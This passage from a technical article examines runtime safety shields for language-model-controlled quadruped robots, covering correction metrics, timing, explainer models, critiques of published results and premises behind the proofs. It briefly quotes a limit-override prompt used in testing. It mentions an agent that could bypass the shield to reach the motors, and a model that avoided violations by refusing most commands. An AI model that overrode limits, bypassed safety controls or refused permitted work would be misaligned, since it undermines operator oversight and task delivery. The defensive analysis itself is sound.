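| 5 | 10 | yes | only 10 | 11 | **10** | **10** |

The region-based shield changes only the last value, replacing the planner's 11 with 10. The 11 breaks the second rule because it is greater than x. The first rule requires y to be at least 10 in the fifth step because x was 5 in the fourth, so 10 is the only value that satisfies both rules. A filter that did not remember the fourth step might choose 9 or 0, which satisfy the second rule but break the first.

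The controller-based shield also overrides the 6 and the 5, although neither breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. It lets 13 and 16 through because they satisfy exactly the same conditions as the controller's own 10. In the third step, for example, both 10 and 13 are at least 10 and greater than x.

With plain true/false outputs, only one output would match the controller's choice, so a controller-based shield could ignore the planner without changing the result. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that such a shield is useful only when many output values give the rules' conditions the same truth values. On the SafeTap robot, the five system rules refer only to the command's speed, gait and jump fields. A controller-based shield would therefore never change the turn field, and an operator could still steer left and right even if the internal controller only walked slowly.

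### Choosing the nearest safe command

When the command is a single integer, the shield can easily find the safe value nearest to the planner's proposal, but with real numbers there may be no nearest safe value. If the speed must be strictly below 3 and the planner proposes 9, then 2.9 is safe, but 2.99 is nearer to the proposal, and 2.999 is nearer still. Rodríguez and colleagues accept any safe value whose distance from the proposal is within a small tolerance of the best possible distance. An engineer can often avoid the problem by writing "at most 3" instead of "below 3".

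If the provider uses an SMT solver, the engineer can state the preference for a nearby value as a *soft condition*, which the solver meets if it can. Two soft conditions may conflict, for example "stay close to the proposal" and "prefer speeds above 5", so the engineer gives them weights. Because the rules remain hard conditions, a badly chosen soft condition can make the robot move awkwardly but cannot make the shield break a rule.

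#### Distances between packed words

A SafeTap command is a single 17-bit word, and both obvious ways to measure the distance between two such words give bad results.

The first is the *Hamming distance*, the number of bits in which two words differ. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses it to choose between corrections of true/false outputs. It works well there because each bit is a separate signal. But the bits of a speed field together encode one number, and similar speeds can have very different codes. Speeds 7 and 8 differ by only one, yet their codes, 0111 and 1000, differ in all four bits.

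If the floor is slippery and the planner proposes speed 9 (1001 in binary), choosing the replacement by Hamming distance gives speed 1, although speed 3 is closer to 9.

| Safe speed | Code | Levels away from 9 | Bits different from 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 0001 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0010 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0011 | 6 | 2 |

The second way is to read the whole word as a number and subtract. The jump bit is the highest bit in SafeTap's layout and adds 65,536 to the word's value, while one speed level adds only 1,024. Suppose the battery is low, the ground is flat and dry, and the planner proposes a jump while walking at speed 2. The shield has to clear the jump bit, so the numerically nearest safe command is 65,535, the largest word without that bit. Its other 16 bits are all 1. If the gaits are numbered in the order walk, trot, pace, gallop, the robot would crouch and gallop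 at speed 15.

A sensible measure looks at the fields separately and adds up the changes:

distance = w₁ · (change in speed) + w₂ · (cost of changing the gait) + w₃ · (1 if the turn changes) + w₄ · (1 if the crouch changes) + w₅ · (1 if the jump changes)

The weights w₁ to w₅ set how much each change counts. With this measure, the shield clears the jump bit and changes nothing else. The gait needs its own small table of penalties because its codes are labels, not quantities. Pace has the code closest to gallop's, but the engineer may consider a trot the better substitute.

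The weights do not matter for SafeTap's five system rules, because each rule restricts only one field of the command, so the shield can correct each field independently.

#### Commands that make sense as a whole

However, correcting fields independently can produce a strange combination. The formal example rules limit speed on slippery ground but not gait, so the nearest correction of a gallop at speed 12 is a gallop at speed 3. In the paper's example of an override, the robot instead switches to a trot at moderate speed. To get this result, the engineer would need another rule, such as the ban on galloping on slippery terrain that Rodríguez and Sánchez mention in their introduction.

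The foot-contact patterns also have to match the gait. If the shield changes a gallop to a trot but keeps the gallop's patterns, the command is inconsistent. The engineer can add a rule that a trot must alternate between the two diagonal pairs of feet, 1001 and 0110. Alternatively, a program after the shield can fill in the patterns for the gait the shield sends. This is simpler, but the shield no longer checks the patterns, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "at least one foot stays on the ground".

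#### Nearest now or smoothest overall

Choosing the safe command nearest to the planner's proposal in one step can lead to a larger correction in the next. In the braking example, the robot is at distance 10 from a wall with speed 4, and the planner keeps proposing speed 6. A shield that always picks the nearest safe speed sends 5, 3, 2, 0. The sequence 4, 4, 2, 0 is also safe and brings the robot to the wall in the same number of steps, with gentler changes of speed.

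To keep signals smooth, the shield by Wu and colleagues corrects a faulty value by looking for the permitted value closest to the average of the last few outputs, ignoring the faulty one. In one of their examples, the error in a car engine's air-fuel ratio must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A solver that merely satisfied this rule could return −0.19 in one step and 0 in the next, and the rest of the engine might not cope with such jumps.

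The nearest safe command is the better default because a language model's command usually reflects what somebody wants the robot to do. Ignoring the proposal makes sense when a malfunction produced it. If the movements are jerky, the engineer can add the difference from the last executed speed to the distance measure.

### Checking a held command in every control step

If a language model on a remote server takes two seconds to answer, a robot with a 50 Hz control loop runs 100 control steps in the meantime, so the shield and the language model have to run at different rates. The translator stores each new command in the robot's memory. In every control step, the shield reads the stored command and checks it against the latest sensor reading.

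Rodríguez and Sánchez describe a simpler arrangement in which the operator or planner issues a new sentence at every control step. No human operator can issue the 50 sentences a second that a 50 Hz controller would need, so a real robot has to hold each command across several steps.

The next table shows a held command for speed 9. As in the earlier example, the robot can slow by at most four levels per step and must not exceed speed 3 on slippery ground.

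| Control step | Floor | Held command | Speed sent to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | dry | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | slippery | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | slippery | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | dry | 9 | 7 |

The shield corrects the speed in the third step without a new instruction. It leaves the stored command unchanged, so the robot speeds up again once the floor is dry. If the shield stored its own replacement, the robot would stay at speed 3 until the planner sent another command.

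Not every field can be held. If the jump bit stayed set, the robot would try to jump 50 times a second, so the program that stores the command should clear this bit after one step. The foot-contact patterns are a bigger problem because a SafeTap command contains only the current pattern and the next one, and a robot that held both for two seconds could not walk. A program on the robot therefore has to produce new patterns in every step for the gait the planner has chosen.

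The translator should also replace all 17 bits at once. Otherwise the shield might read the new gait together with the old speed. The shield would still check that combination, so the rules would hold, but the robot would briefly do something nobody had asked for.

A held command needs an expiry time. Otherwise, if the network connection fails, the robot could keep trotting on the last command, and the shield would allow this as long as trotting broke no rule. The engineer can treat the command's age as an environment variable and add the rule "if the command is more than 150 control steps old, the speed is 0". If the specification also assumes that the age rises by at most one per step, the shield can start slowing the robot early enough to meet this rule.

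### How much time a check takes

At 50 Hz, the shield has to finish well within 20 milliseconds to leave time for the motor controller. In their 2024 paper on precomputed functions, Rodríguez and colleagues timed the parts of a controller for the two rules about x and y, with 2 instead of 10. A shield needs the same parts and must also evaluate the planner's command.

| Part | Average time |
|---|---|
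| Classifying the input | 28 ms |
| Running the true/false controller | 0.0025 ms |
| Computing the value with an SMT solver | 0.169 ms |
| Computing the value with a precomputed function | 0.0029 ms |

The slowest part is the classification, which by itself takes longer than a control step. The program checked the current x against the definition of each group of inputs in turn. These definitions contain "there is" and "for all", which makes them slow to check. The researchers note that this part is easy to optimize. For the two rules, the definitions reduce to "x is less than 2" and "x is at least 2", which a processor can check almost instantly. An engineer should make this simplification before installing the shield, because a fast provider helps little if the classification takes 28 milliseconds.

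The AAAI paper compares complete shields with those of Wu and colleagues on 13 specifications for systems such as cars, drones and water tanks. The older shields first use regression on recent outputs to predict a corrected value, then check whether it satisfies the rules. If it does not, they call a solver.

| Average time per control step | Rodríguez and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
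| True/false step | 0.0002 ms | 0.0005 ms |
| Output value | 0.157 ms | 0.557 ms |

The newer shields therefore seem to compute the output value about 3.5 times as fast, but this probably exaggerates the difference. Wu and colleagues report average times of 0.266 milliseconds for corrections by prediction and 0.294 milliseconds for corrections by solver. The figure of 0.557 is close to the sum of these two averages. But Wu and colleagues also write that a correction took at most 0.5 milliseconds, which suggests that each correction uses only one of the two methods and that the times should not be added. If so, the newer shields are less than twice as fast. The older times also come from a 2019 paper, so faster hardware may explain part of the remaining difference.

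For a robot with a 50 Hz loop, the comparison hardly matters, because even 0.557 milliseconds is less than 3% of a control step. Looking for the output closest to the proposal also adds little time, raising the newer shields' average from 0.157 to 0.171 milliseconds.

The same delay can matter more with a faster planner. In another experiment in the AAAI paper, a small neural network steered an agent through a grid, and the shield increased the running time by about 200%. A language model takes so much longer to answer that the shield would account for only a tiny share of the running time.

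#### Slow cases and changing rules

A low average time can still include occasional slow steps, and a robot may fall during a single one. An SMT solver has no guaranteed time limit, which is one reason Rodríguez and colleagues replaced it with precomputed functions. If an engineer still wants to use a solver, for example for a complicated distance measure, the shield should also store one safe command for each combination of state and input group, to send whenever the solver misses its deadline. Walking at speed 2 without jumping would always satisfy SafeTap's five system rules.

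Rules that change while the robot is running are much harder to handle in time. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues) describes shields that adapt to new parameters at run time. Adapting took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch. At 50 Hz, even a 0.2-second delay would last ten control steps.

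If only a number in the rules changes, the engineer can avoid computing a new shield by making that number a sensor input. A single precomputed shield can then enforce the rule "the speed is at most the current limit" for every limit, provided that the rules also specify how quickly the limit can drop. For other rule changes, the robot could compute the new shield in the background while the old one keeps running. It can switch safely only if its current situation lies in the new shield's winning region.

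### Explaining overrides to the planner

A planner that is not told about overrides may keep proposing the same unsafe command. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore add a second language model, the *explainer*, which describes each override in words. When a language model does the planning, these explanations become part of its input. The loop then runs from the planner to the translator, the shield, the explainer and back to the planner. All three language models are copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different prompts.

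The explainer receives the original sentence, the proposed and corrected commands, the shield's state, and the history of sensor readings and commands. Its prompt also contains the rule that caused the override, the relevant sensor values, the differences between the two commands, and a few explanations written by people. The explainer must name the safety constraint and preserve the user's intent where possible. For "Gallop forward quickly", it might answer that the ground is slippery, that a fast gallop could make the robot unstable, and that the robot has switched to a slower, steadier gait.

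The planner receives the history, including sensor readings, and may also receive the mission's goals and records of earlier runs. Its prompt contains SayTap-style locomotion examples and encourages step-by-step reasoning. None of the three models has direct access to the formal safety rules, so the planner can learn about a rule only from an explanation given after the shield overrides one of its proposals. After a few overrides it may infer that slippery ground requires low speed, but it has no information about rules that have not yet caused an override.

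The shield's guarantee holds even if the planner knows the rules. An engineer could put a plain-language version of them in the planner's prompt from the start, which would probably prevent many overrides. Rodríguez and Sánchez did not test this option, but they did compare planners with and without explanations. With explanations, their planner repeated fewer unsafe proposals but still repeated some.

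#### When no rule has been broken

The prompt refers to "the rule that caused the override", but the command may not have broken any rule. Speed 9 breaks no rule on a dry floor, but in the table with the held command, the shield reduces it to 7 because the robot could not slow down in time if the floor became slippery in the next step. To explain this correctly, the explainer needs that possible event as well as the current readings. A program could supply the event by looking up the environment's winning moves after the proposed command.

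A controller-based shield's changes are even harder to explain. In the five-step trace, the shield changed 6 to 10 only because its internal controller happened to choose a different combination of truth values. An explainer that must name a safety constraint might name one that doesn't exist, and the planner would then avoid safe commands. The robot would still follow its rules, because every new command has to pass the shield, but it might become needlessly slow.

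Explanations can also go out of date. "Do not gallop" is bad advice once the floor is dry, whereas "do not gallop while the floor is slippery" stays correct. The shield checks a held command 50 times a second, so it could trigger 50 nearly identical explanations every second. Sending one only when the correction or the reason for it changes is enough. In the table with the held command, this happens in steps 1, 3 and 5.

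For simple rules, an ordinary program could write the explanations from a template, such as "speed reduced from 9 to 3 because the floor is slippery". The program would be faster than a language model and could not invent a reason. Rodríguez and Sánchez instead suggest giving the planner the explainer's complete chain of reasoning, which they think might reduce overrides further.

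## Testing a shield and reading the published results

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested the whole loop of planner, translator, shield and explainer in simulation. The shielded robot never broke a rule, while the unshielded one broke a rule about once per run. Since the theory predicts that the shielded robot will break no rules, the more important questions are what the tests could have revealed and how much the shield changed the robot's behaviour.

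### The SafeTap experiments

The experiments used four simulated quadruped robots: a light indoor model, a standard research model, a heavy-payload model and a rough-terrain model. They differ in how easily they lose stability, which gait changes they allow and how fast they can move. Each robot went through 120 random scenarios, each lasting 1,000 control steps, or 20 seconds. Each condition therefore covers 480 runs and 2 hours 40 minutes of simulated time.

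The surroundings change quickly. At each control step, the simulator has a 5% chance of picking the terrain again from the four types, which happens about 50 times per run. An obstacle has a 10% chance of appearing, and a disturbance has a 2% chance of starting and lasts one to five steps.

The table gives the number of rule violations for each source of instructions.

| Robot | Human operator | Planner without explanations | Planner with explanations | Any of the three, with shield |
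|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 84 | 97 | 63 | 0 |
| Research | 102 | 118 | 74 | 0 |
| Heavy-payload | 136 | 151 | 98 | 0 |
| Rough-terrain | 173 | 194 | 121 | 0 |
| Total | 495 | 560 | 356 | 0 |

With a human operator, the unshielded robots broke a rule every 19 seconds on average. Most violations came from moving too fast, using an unsuitable gait or not recovering after instability. The planner caused 13% more violations than the human operator. Explanations reduced its violations by 36%, which left fewer than the human operator caused.

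It is unclear how a planner could receive explanations of overrides when no shield was overriding it. The shield may have run in the background without its corrections reaching the robot, or the figures may be counts of unsafe proposals that a shield then corrected.

A second experiment used episodes of 10,000 steps and counted how often the planner repeated an unsafe proposal. Explanations reduced the average number of repeats per robot from 42 to 17, or by 59%, and the reduction was between 57% and 62% for every robot. Rodríguez and Sánchez think this consistency shows that the planner picked up general ideas, such as going slower on slippery ground. They don't report the number of episodes, so readers can't convert the 42 into a rate.

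The third experiment used odd instructions, and the translator produced no invalid commands. Tang and colleagues had already tried a few such instructions on a real robot, which jumped up and down when they told it about a picnic. In the SafeTap version, each robot went through 40 scenarios, for a total of 160,000 control steps.

| Odd instructions, all four robots | Unshielded | Shielded |
|---|---|---|
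| Unsafe events | 123 | 0 |
| Average intervention rate | – | 7.05% |
| Average speed | 10.95 | 7.08 |
| Instability events | 104 | not reported |

### What a count of zero supports

The test counts violations of the same rules that the shield enforces, and the simulator gives the shield exactly the sensor values that the rules mention. A correctly built shield must therefore have zero violations. Any violation would have revealed a bug in the synthesis tool, the stored machine or the code that runs it, so the test is a useful check of an implementation that depends on several programs working together.

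It is much weaker evidence of physical safety. A speed limit of 3 on slippery ground might still be too fast for a real robot on a wet floor, and the robot would then fall without breaking any rule. A simulation could reveal this only if it modeled feet and ground realistically. Rodríguez and Sánchez wrote their simulator in Python with a numerical library and some graphics libraries, and they don't compare its movements with those of a real robot.

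The closest thing to a physical measure is the number of instability events. The unshielded robots had 104 in the test with odd instructions, but there is no figure for the shielded robots. Comparing instability events would have been more informative than counting violations, because the shield rules out violations by construction but not instability events.

None of the five example rules for the system mentions obstacles or wind, so a robot could run into a wall and still get a perfect score.

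Rodríguez and Sánchez describe their work as a first step towards deployment. They name discretization, sensor noise and contact with the ground as problems to solve on hardware, and they are working on a different quadruped because SayTap's is not open source. Tang and colleagues have already used the command interface on a real robot, transferring their controller from simulation to a Unitree A1 without further training.

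#### A filter with five instructions

The experiments compare the shield only with no filter at all. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, point out that simple monitoring programs can easily enforce limits with a clear threshold, such as stopping when a person comes within half a metre. Most of SafeTap's example rules are of this kind. The following filter would satisfy all five:

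1. If the ground is slippery, reduce any speed above 3 to 3.
2. If the last executed speed was above 10, reduce any speed above 5 to 5.
3. If the slope is above 8, replace a gallop with a trot.
4. If the battery is below 2, clear the jump bit.
5. During a disturbance, walk.

An engineer could write this in a few minutes. It stores only one number, and it would also score zero in every column of the first table.

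The shield has an advantage over the simple filter when the rules interact over time. As in the earlier example with speed 9, the simple filter could let the robot go so fast on dry ground that it can't slow down in time when the ground turns slippery. This happens to the ground about nine times per run in this simulator, so the difference would appear quickly. The four robots have different permitted gait changes, which could create such interactions, but Rodríguez and Sánchez do not list the rules they tested.

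They also leave out the number of rules, the size of the finished machine and the time it took to compute. Without these, readers can learn little from the experiments about how the method would perform with a larger set of rules.

### Figures that do not fit together

The test with odd instructions reports enough numbers to check them against each other, and several do not match.

If the intervention rate is a share of control steps, 7.05% of 160,000 steps is about 11,300 overrides. The unshielded runs had only 123 unsafe events, or 0.08% of steps, so the shield made about 92 overrides for every unsafe event in those runs. Part of the difference could be because a shield sometimes has to act early, before a violation becomes unavoidable, or because a shield built around a single controller also overrides safe commands. An unsafe event may also be a whole stretch of steps in which the robot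 keeps breaking a rule.

**Overrides and speed.** The average speed fell by 3.87 levels. Overrides changed 7.05% of the steps, and each could lower the speed by at most 15 levels, so they could directly lower the average by at most 1.06. For the average to fall by 3.87, the robot must have been slower in at least 26% of the steps. Perhaps the figures are for the speed of the robot's body, which takes time to recover after an override, or the intervention rate counts a long correction only once.

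An average speed of 10.95 requires at least 66% of the commands to be above speed 3. The ground is slippery about a quarter of the time, and the translator does not know when, because it reads only the sentence. If the commands were unrelated to the terrain, about 17% of all steps, or more than 26,000, should have broken the slippery-ground speed limit of 3. Counting each slippery stretch only once would still give about 1,000 violations, far more than 123.

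**Speed and the cooldown rule.** If the cooldown rule requires the speed to fall to 5 or less in the next step, a robot that obeys it cannot average more than 10. Every step above 10 is followed by one at 5 or below, and the two together average at most 10. The unshielded rough-terrain robot averaged 12.6. A step that breaks the rule can exceed 10 by at most five levels, so more than half of this robot's 40,000 steps must have broken it. The reported number of unsafe events for this robot is 41. (If the speed only has to fall *eventually*, this calculation does not apply.)

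The shielded speeds, however, fit the example rules well. A robot that keeps to 3 for a quarter of the time and averages at most 10 otherwise can average up to about 8.3 overall, and the four shielded robots averaged between 6.4 and 7.8.

Most of this would make sense if the shield changed far more than 7% of the steps and "unsafe event" means something rarer than a step that breaks an example rule. The tested rules may also have had looser limits than the published examples, perhaps with different limits for each robot. The logs of commands and overrides would be enough to check these explanations.

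The intervention rate under ordinary instructions is another mismatch. Rodríguez and Sánchez write that odd instructions raised the rate only slightly, but the experiment with 10,000-step episodes averaged 5.2 corrections per episode, or 0.05% of steps, about 136 times lower than 7.05%. The planner in that experiment may have chosen safer actions, or the two figures may count different things.

These problems make it hard to tell how intrusive the shield was, which matters a lot to anyone who has to use the robot. They don't cast doubt on the counts of zero violations, which follow from the shield's construction if the software works.

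### Model inference in 3.6 milliseconds

The reported running times have a similar problem. In each control step, the translator's language model took 3.58 milliseconds on average, the shield 0.095 and the physics simulation 6.95. The total, about 10.6 milliseconds, is well within the 20 available.

The shield's time is plausible for a table lookup and a precomputed function, but the translator's time of 3.58 milliseconds is far too short for an answer from a hosted model. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of clinical questions, reports a median response time of 8.78 seconds for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those answers were probably longer than a robot command, but even very short answers take much longer than a few milliseconds. When the research group Epoch AI timed one-word replies from the newer Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned off, the reply began after about 1.1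 seconds for a prompt of 50,000 tokens. Extending the fitted line to a very short prompt gives about 0.5 seconds.

Language models also take seconds to respond when they drive robots. Bajrami and colleagues measured a median of 4.9 seconds per operator command for Claude Haiku 4.5, including the calls that read the sensors. A small model on a local graphics card, with no network delay, took 1.26 seconds. The planner in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) averaged 7.0 seconds per planned action. Newer models are not necessarily faster. The median response in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) took 15.4 seconds when the model worked from camera images alone, although one response could contain several actions.

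The figure of 3.58 milliseconds per step is most likely an average. Over 1,000 control steps, it adds up to 3.58 seconds, which is a normal time for a single call to a hosted model. Rodríguez and Sánchez may have called the translator about once per run and divided the time by the number of steps. SayTap also calls its language model only once per instruction. The figure could instead be the time to retrieve stored answers or to run the parser alone.

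If the translator answered only once per run, two results mean less than they seem to. The finding that it never produced an invalid command would come from about 160 translations, not 160,000. The robot would also have to wait about 180 control steps for its first command, so the 20-millisecond limit would apply to the shield and the motor controller but not to the language model.

### A shielded robot with a learned policy

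Kim and colleagues provide better evidence about physical outcomes, although their planner is a policy trained by reinforcement learning and uses no language. Their simulated wheeled robot has to reach a target in an unknown environment using only 23 lidar distance readings, its own position and direction, and the target's position. At each step, the policy chooses how far to turn and how far to move, both as real numbers.

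The policy earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each further step. During training, it reached a success rate of 98.1%, with collisions in 1.2% of episodes. Kim and colleagues say they added a shield because more training did not bring the collisions down to zero.

#### The rules

The robot turns before it moves, so turning and moving have separate rules. The rules forbid a right turn if any lidar reading is below a threshold, which Kim and colleagues calculated in advance from the area the robot sweeps in its largest turn. Left turns have a matching rule.

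For forward movement, suppose a lidar beam detects an obstacle at distance l. After the turn, the beam makes an angle θ with a line running sideways through the robot. The obstacle is then l·|cos θ| to the side and l·|sin θ| ahead. With W for the robot's width, H for the distance by which its front extends beyond the lidar, and a for the forward step, the rule is:

if l·|cos θ| ≤ W/2, then a + H < l·|sin θ|.

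If the obstacle is in the robot's path, the robot must stop short of it. This rule applies to every beam in front of the robot, and a similar rule applies behind it.

Checking a single step is enough here because the robot can always stay where it is in the next step, whereas a galloping quadruped cannot stop so suddenly. The collision rules therefore don't test a shield's ability to brake early enough, which is the main advantage of computing a winning region.

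#### The results

Kim and colleagues tested five policies in 500 runs each. Two were fully trained, two came from an earlier stage of training, and one was a fully trained policy without its lidar readings. They added the shield in three stages: first the collision rules, then the rule against repeating a recent action in the same place, and finally an optimizer that picks a safe action close to the proposed one. Each cell gives the success rate and then the collision rate, as percentages.

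| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Plus loop rule | Plus optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Expert A without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The unshielded experts did clearly worse in these tests than the 98.1% from training, so the first column is the right baseline for judging the shield.

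The collision rules eliminated collisions but hardly changed the success rates of the four normal policies. Runs that would have ended in a crash ended in a timeout instead, with the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. The loop rule got some of these robots unstuck and raised success by two or three percentage points compared with no shield. For the policy without lidar, the shield prevented nearly all collisions, and all three stages together raised success from 22% to 69%.

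Because the study counts actual collisions, it could show, as SafeTap's test could not, that a robot can collide even when its shield enforces its rules. With the full shield, the policy without lidar still collided in about 1% of runs, even though the shield itself could read the lidar. The shield's rules only cover obstacles that a lidar beam hits. Kim and colleagues attribute the collisions to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and say that more beams would prevent them.

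Even where the table shows no collisions in 500 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Kim and colleagues also tried to make the policy safer through training alone, with a method that penalises unsafe behaviour and adjusts the penalty during training. The five best policies from 50 training runs collided in 5% to 9% of tests. Kim and colleagues describe this as a marginal improvement over the standard policies, but the standard experts collided in only 3% of tests.

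In a second environment, four agents had to cross to opposite sides of a map while keeping a minimum distance from each other. The shield reduced collisions from 35–49% to zero and raised success from 53–66% to at least 93%. The improvement is large partly because nobody had trained the unshielded agents to avoid each other. Each agent's full state was also visible, so there were no gaps between beams.

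The shield checks an action the same way whatever its source, so the collision results should carry over to a language-model planner. The success rates may not carry over, because this policy chose a new action at every step from fresh sensor readings, whereas a robot has to follow a language model's command for seconds, and the shield may be overriding that command the whole time.

### What to test before using a shield

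An engineer with a finished shield can run the following tests first in simulation and then, carefully, on the robot. The examples use SafeTap's fields.

1. **Replay unsafe commands.** Record the commands from unshielded runs and send the same sequence to the shielded robot, on the same terrain. Every difference in behaviour is then due to the shield. Add commands on both sides of a limit. In the slippery-floor example, speed 7 should pass on dry ground and speed 8 should not. Include attempts to talk the planner out of its limits, such as "ignore the slow speed and just move there", which Bajrami and colleagues used.

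2. **Violate the assumptions.** Let the slope jump by ten levels in one step, or let an obstacle reading go from 1 to 3. The guarantee no longer covers these cases, but the shield should still send a sensible command, and the robot should return to the winning region soon afterwards. The simulation should also use finer values than the shield's model does. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, ran shields in a realistic driving simulator and occasionally reached situations in which the shield had no permitted action left, because of rounding. No safety violation followed, but they had deliberately built the model with weak brakes and strong acceleration.

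3. **Make the sensors fail.** Freeze the terrain reading at "flat", disconnect a sensor in the middle of a run, and add noise. Judge the result by the true state of the simulation instead of the sensor reading. In the tests by Bajrami and colleagues, the distance sensor had an error of up to 0.1 metres, and 3 of the 61 violations by hosted models occurred when the measured distance was acceptable but the true distance was not. A shield that reads the same sensor would make the same mistake unless its rules include a margin.

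4. **Include the delays.** A simulator that pauses while the language model is thinking makes the robot look better than it is. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboClock*, tested robots on 60 tasks with time limits. With pauses, the best agent based on a vision-language model completed 19.0% of the tasks in time. When the clock kept running, none completed more than 8.2%. Their method is easy to copy: measure how long the model takes, then run the simulation for that long with the old command still active. Sensor readings can be late as well. Cano Córdoba and colleagues computed shields that allow for this, and these shields braked earlier and intervened for longer. Computing a shield for two cars at a crossing took 13 seconds for a delay of one step (half a second) and 167 seconds for three steps.

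5. **Compare with a simple filter.** Write the obvious threshold checks and run them on the same scenarios. If they also prevent every violation and interfere no more often, the robot does not need a synthesized shield. The scenarios should include limits on how fast the robot can brake or change gait, where the simple filter should fail.

6. **Measure the intervention rate.** Report the share of control steps in which the executed command differs from the proposed one, and separately the number of uninterrupted corrections. For safety rules, also count how many of the overridden commands were inside the winning region. A permissive shield should have none, so this number directly measures how many safe commands the shield blocks.

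7. **Measure task success.** Give the robot a destination and a time limit, and record arrivals, falls, collisions and timeouts with and without the shield. Counting violations alone rewards a robot for doing nothing. In a simulation by Bajrami and colleagues, one language model broke no rules at all, but it achieved this by flatly refusing 62% of its commands.

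## What is guaranteed when the planner is a learned model

The proof behind a shield covers every planner, whereas tests can cover only some of the instructions a language model might receive. In their AAAI paper, Rodríguez and colleagues prove one theorem for each of the two kinds of shield. In both theorems, D is any program that proposes commands, S is the shield, D · S is the two running together, and φ is the set of rules, including any assumptions about the environment.

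- If S runs a controller synthesized from φ, then D · S satisfies φ for every D.
- If φ contains only safety rules and S enforces their winning region, then D · S satisfies φ for every D.

On a robot that follows language, D consists of the planner and the translator. Let xₜ be the sensor reading in control step t and yₜ the command that the robot executes. Both theorems then mean that

for every D and all readings x₀, x₁, x₂, ..., the trace (x₀, y₀), (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), ... satisfies φ.

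### Why the proof needs no model of the planner

Region-based shields can be proved safe by induction. The robot starts inside the winning region. By definition, every situation in the region has at least one safe move for each possible sensor reading. The shield sends only safe moves, so the next situation is also in the region, and the same argument applies to it. The robot therefore never leaves the region and never breaks a safety rule.

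The planner D can only pick one of the safe moves, and the argument holds however it picks. D can be a model that hallucinates, a model that follows an attacker's prompt, or a random number generator. It could also have a copy of the shield and know every future sensor reading. The argument requires only that the command be a value in the chosen theory, which the parser ensures.

The proof therefore doesn't require access to the language model's weights. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that one shield works for many variants of a planner, and that computing it usually takes less computation than verifying a neural network. If a company replaces or retrains the model, the proof still applies.

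D can also contain other safety measures, such as a cautious prompt or a second filter, but the theorems cover only the rules of the last shield in the chain. Suppose one shield limits the speed to 3 on slippery ground, and the shield after it requires a speed of at least 5 on a road crossing. On a slippery crossing, the second shield raises the speed from 3 to 5 and breaks the first shield's rule. Putting all the rules into one specification is safer because the synthesis tool would report the conflict.

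### What the proof takes for granted

The trace in the theorems is a sequence of sensor words and command words. The theorems do not cover floors, legs or people, so concluding that the robot itself is safe requires seven further premises.

| Premise | Example of a failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The rules match what the engineer meant | speed 3 is still too fast for wet tiles | the robot falls, but the log contains no violation |
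| The sensor readings are true | the terrain sensor reports a wet floor as "flat" | two sensors disagree, or the robot slips on "flat" ground |
| The robot moves as the rules assume | it can slow by only two levels per step on ice, not four | the measured speed stays above the commanded speed |
| The environment keeps the assumptions | a kerb raises the slope by ten levels in one step | two consecutive readings differ by more than two levels |
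| The shield answers on time | a solver call takes 30 milliseconds | timestamps show a late or repeated command |
| Every command passes through the shield | a remote-control app writes directly to the motor controller | the motor controller's log contains commands that the shield never sent |
| The tools and the code are correct | the program reads the speed bits in reverse order | a separate monitor finds a violation in the log |

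The rules can also fail by being unrealizable or self-defeating, but the engineer can find those problems before building the shield.

SafeTap's speed rules limit only the commanded speed, so a robot commanded to move at speed 3 on ice may still slide at speed 7 without breaking them. To limit the real speed, the engineer has to add it as a sensor reading and assume a worst-case braking rate. This makes the robot slower. In the slippery-floor example, assuming the robot can slow by two levels per step instead of four lowers the limit on dry ground from speed 7 to 5.

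When the shield is late, a typical motor controller repeats the last command, which the shield approved for an earlier sensor reading. A robot moving at speed 7 would then keep that speed for the first step on a slippery floor and break the limit. A hardware timer can prevent this by sending a stored command to brake as hard as possible. The timer has to run outside the shield's program so that it still works if that program crashes.

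Rodríguez and Sánchez state that none of their three language models can bypass the shield. On a real robot, this requires the shield to be the only program with permission to write to the motor controller. A language-model agent that can run code on the same computer might reach the motors another way, so it is safer to run the shield on a separate processor.

The finished shield is a finite-state machine, so an independent model checker can compare it with the rules. The engineer then has to trust the checker and the code that runs the machine, but not the synthesis tool. The separate monitor in the table is easy to build because it only evaluates the rules on recorded readings and commands.

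### Wrong sensor readings

The premise about sensors is probably the hardest to satisfy, because a reading such as the terrain type may come from a neural network that classifies camera images. At 50 Hz, a network that is wrong once in 10,000 steps gives the shield a wrong label about 18 times an hour.

The danger depends on whether the errors are isolated or consecutive. An isolated error lasts 20 milliseconds, in which a heavy robot may barely start to speed up. But consecutive images look alike, so errors tend to come in groups. If all 18 came in a row, they would last 0.36 seconds, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would cover 36 centimetres in that time.

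A single wrong reading can have a lasting effect if the rule depends on earlier readings. Suppose the robot must walk within 50 time steps after a disturbance, and the disturbance lasts only one time step. If the sensor misses it, the shield never starts counting the 50 steps.

#### A margin for numbers

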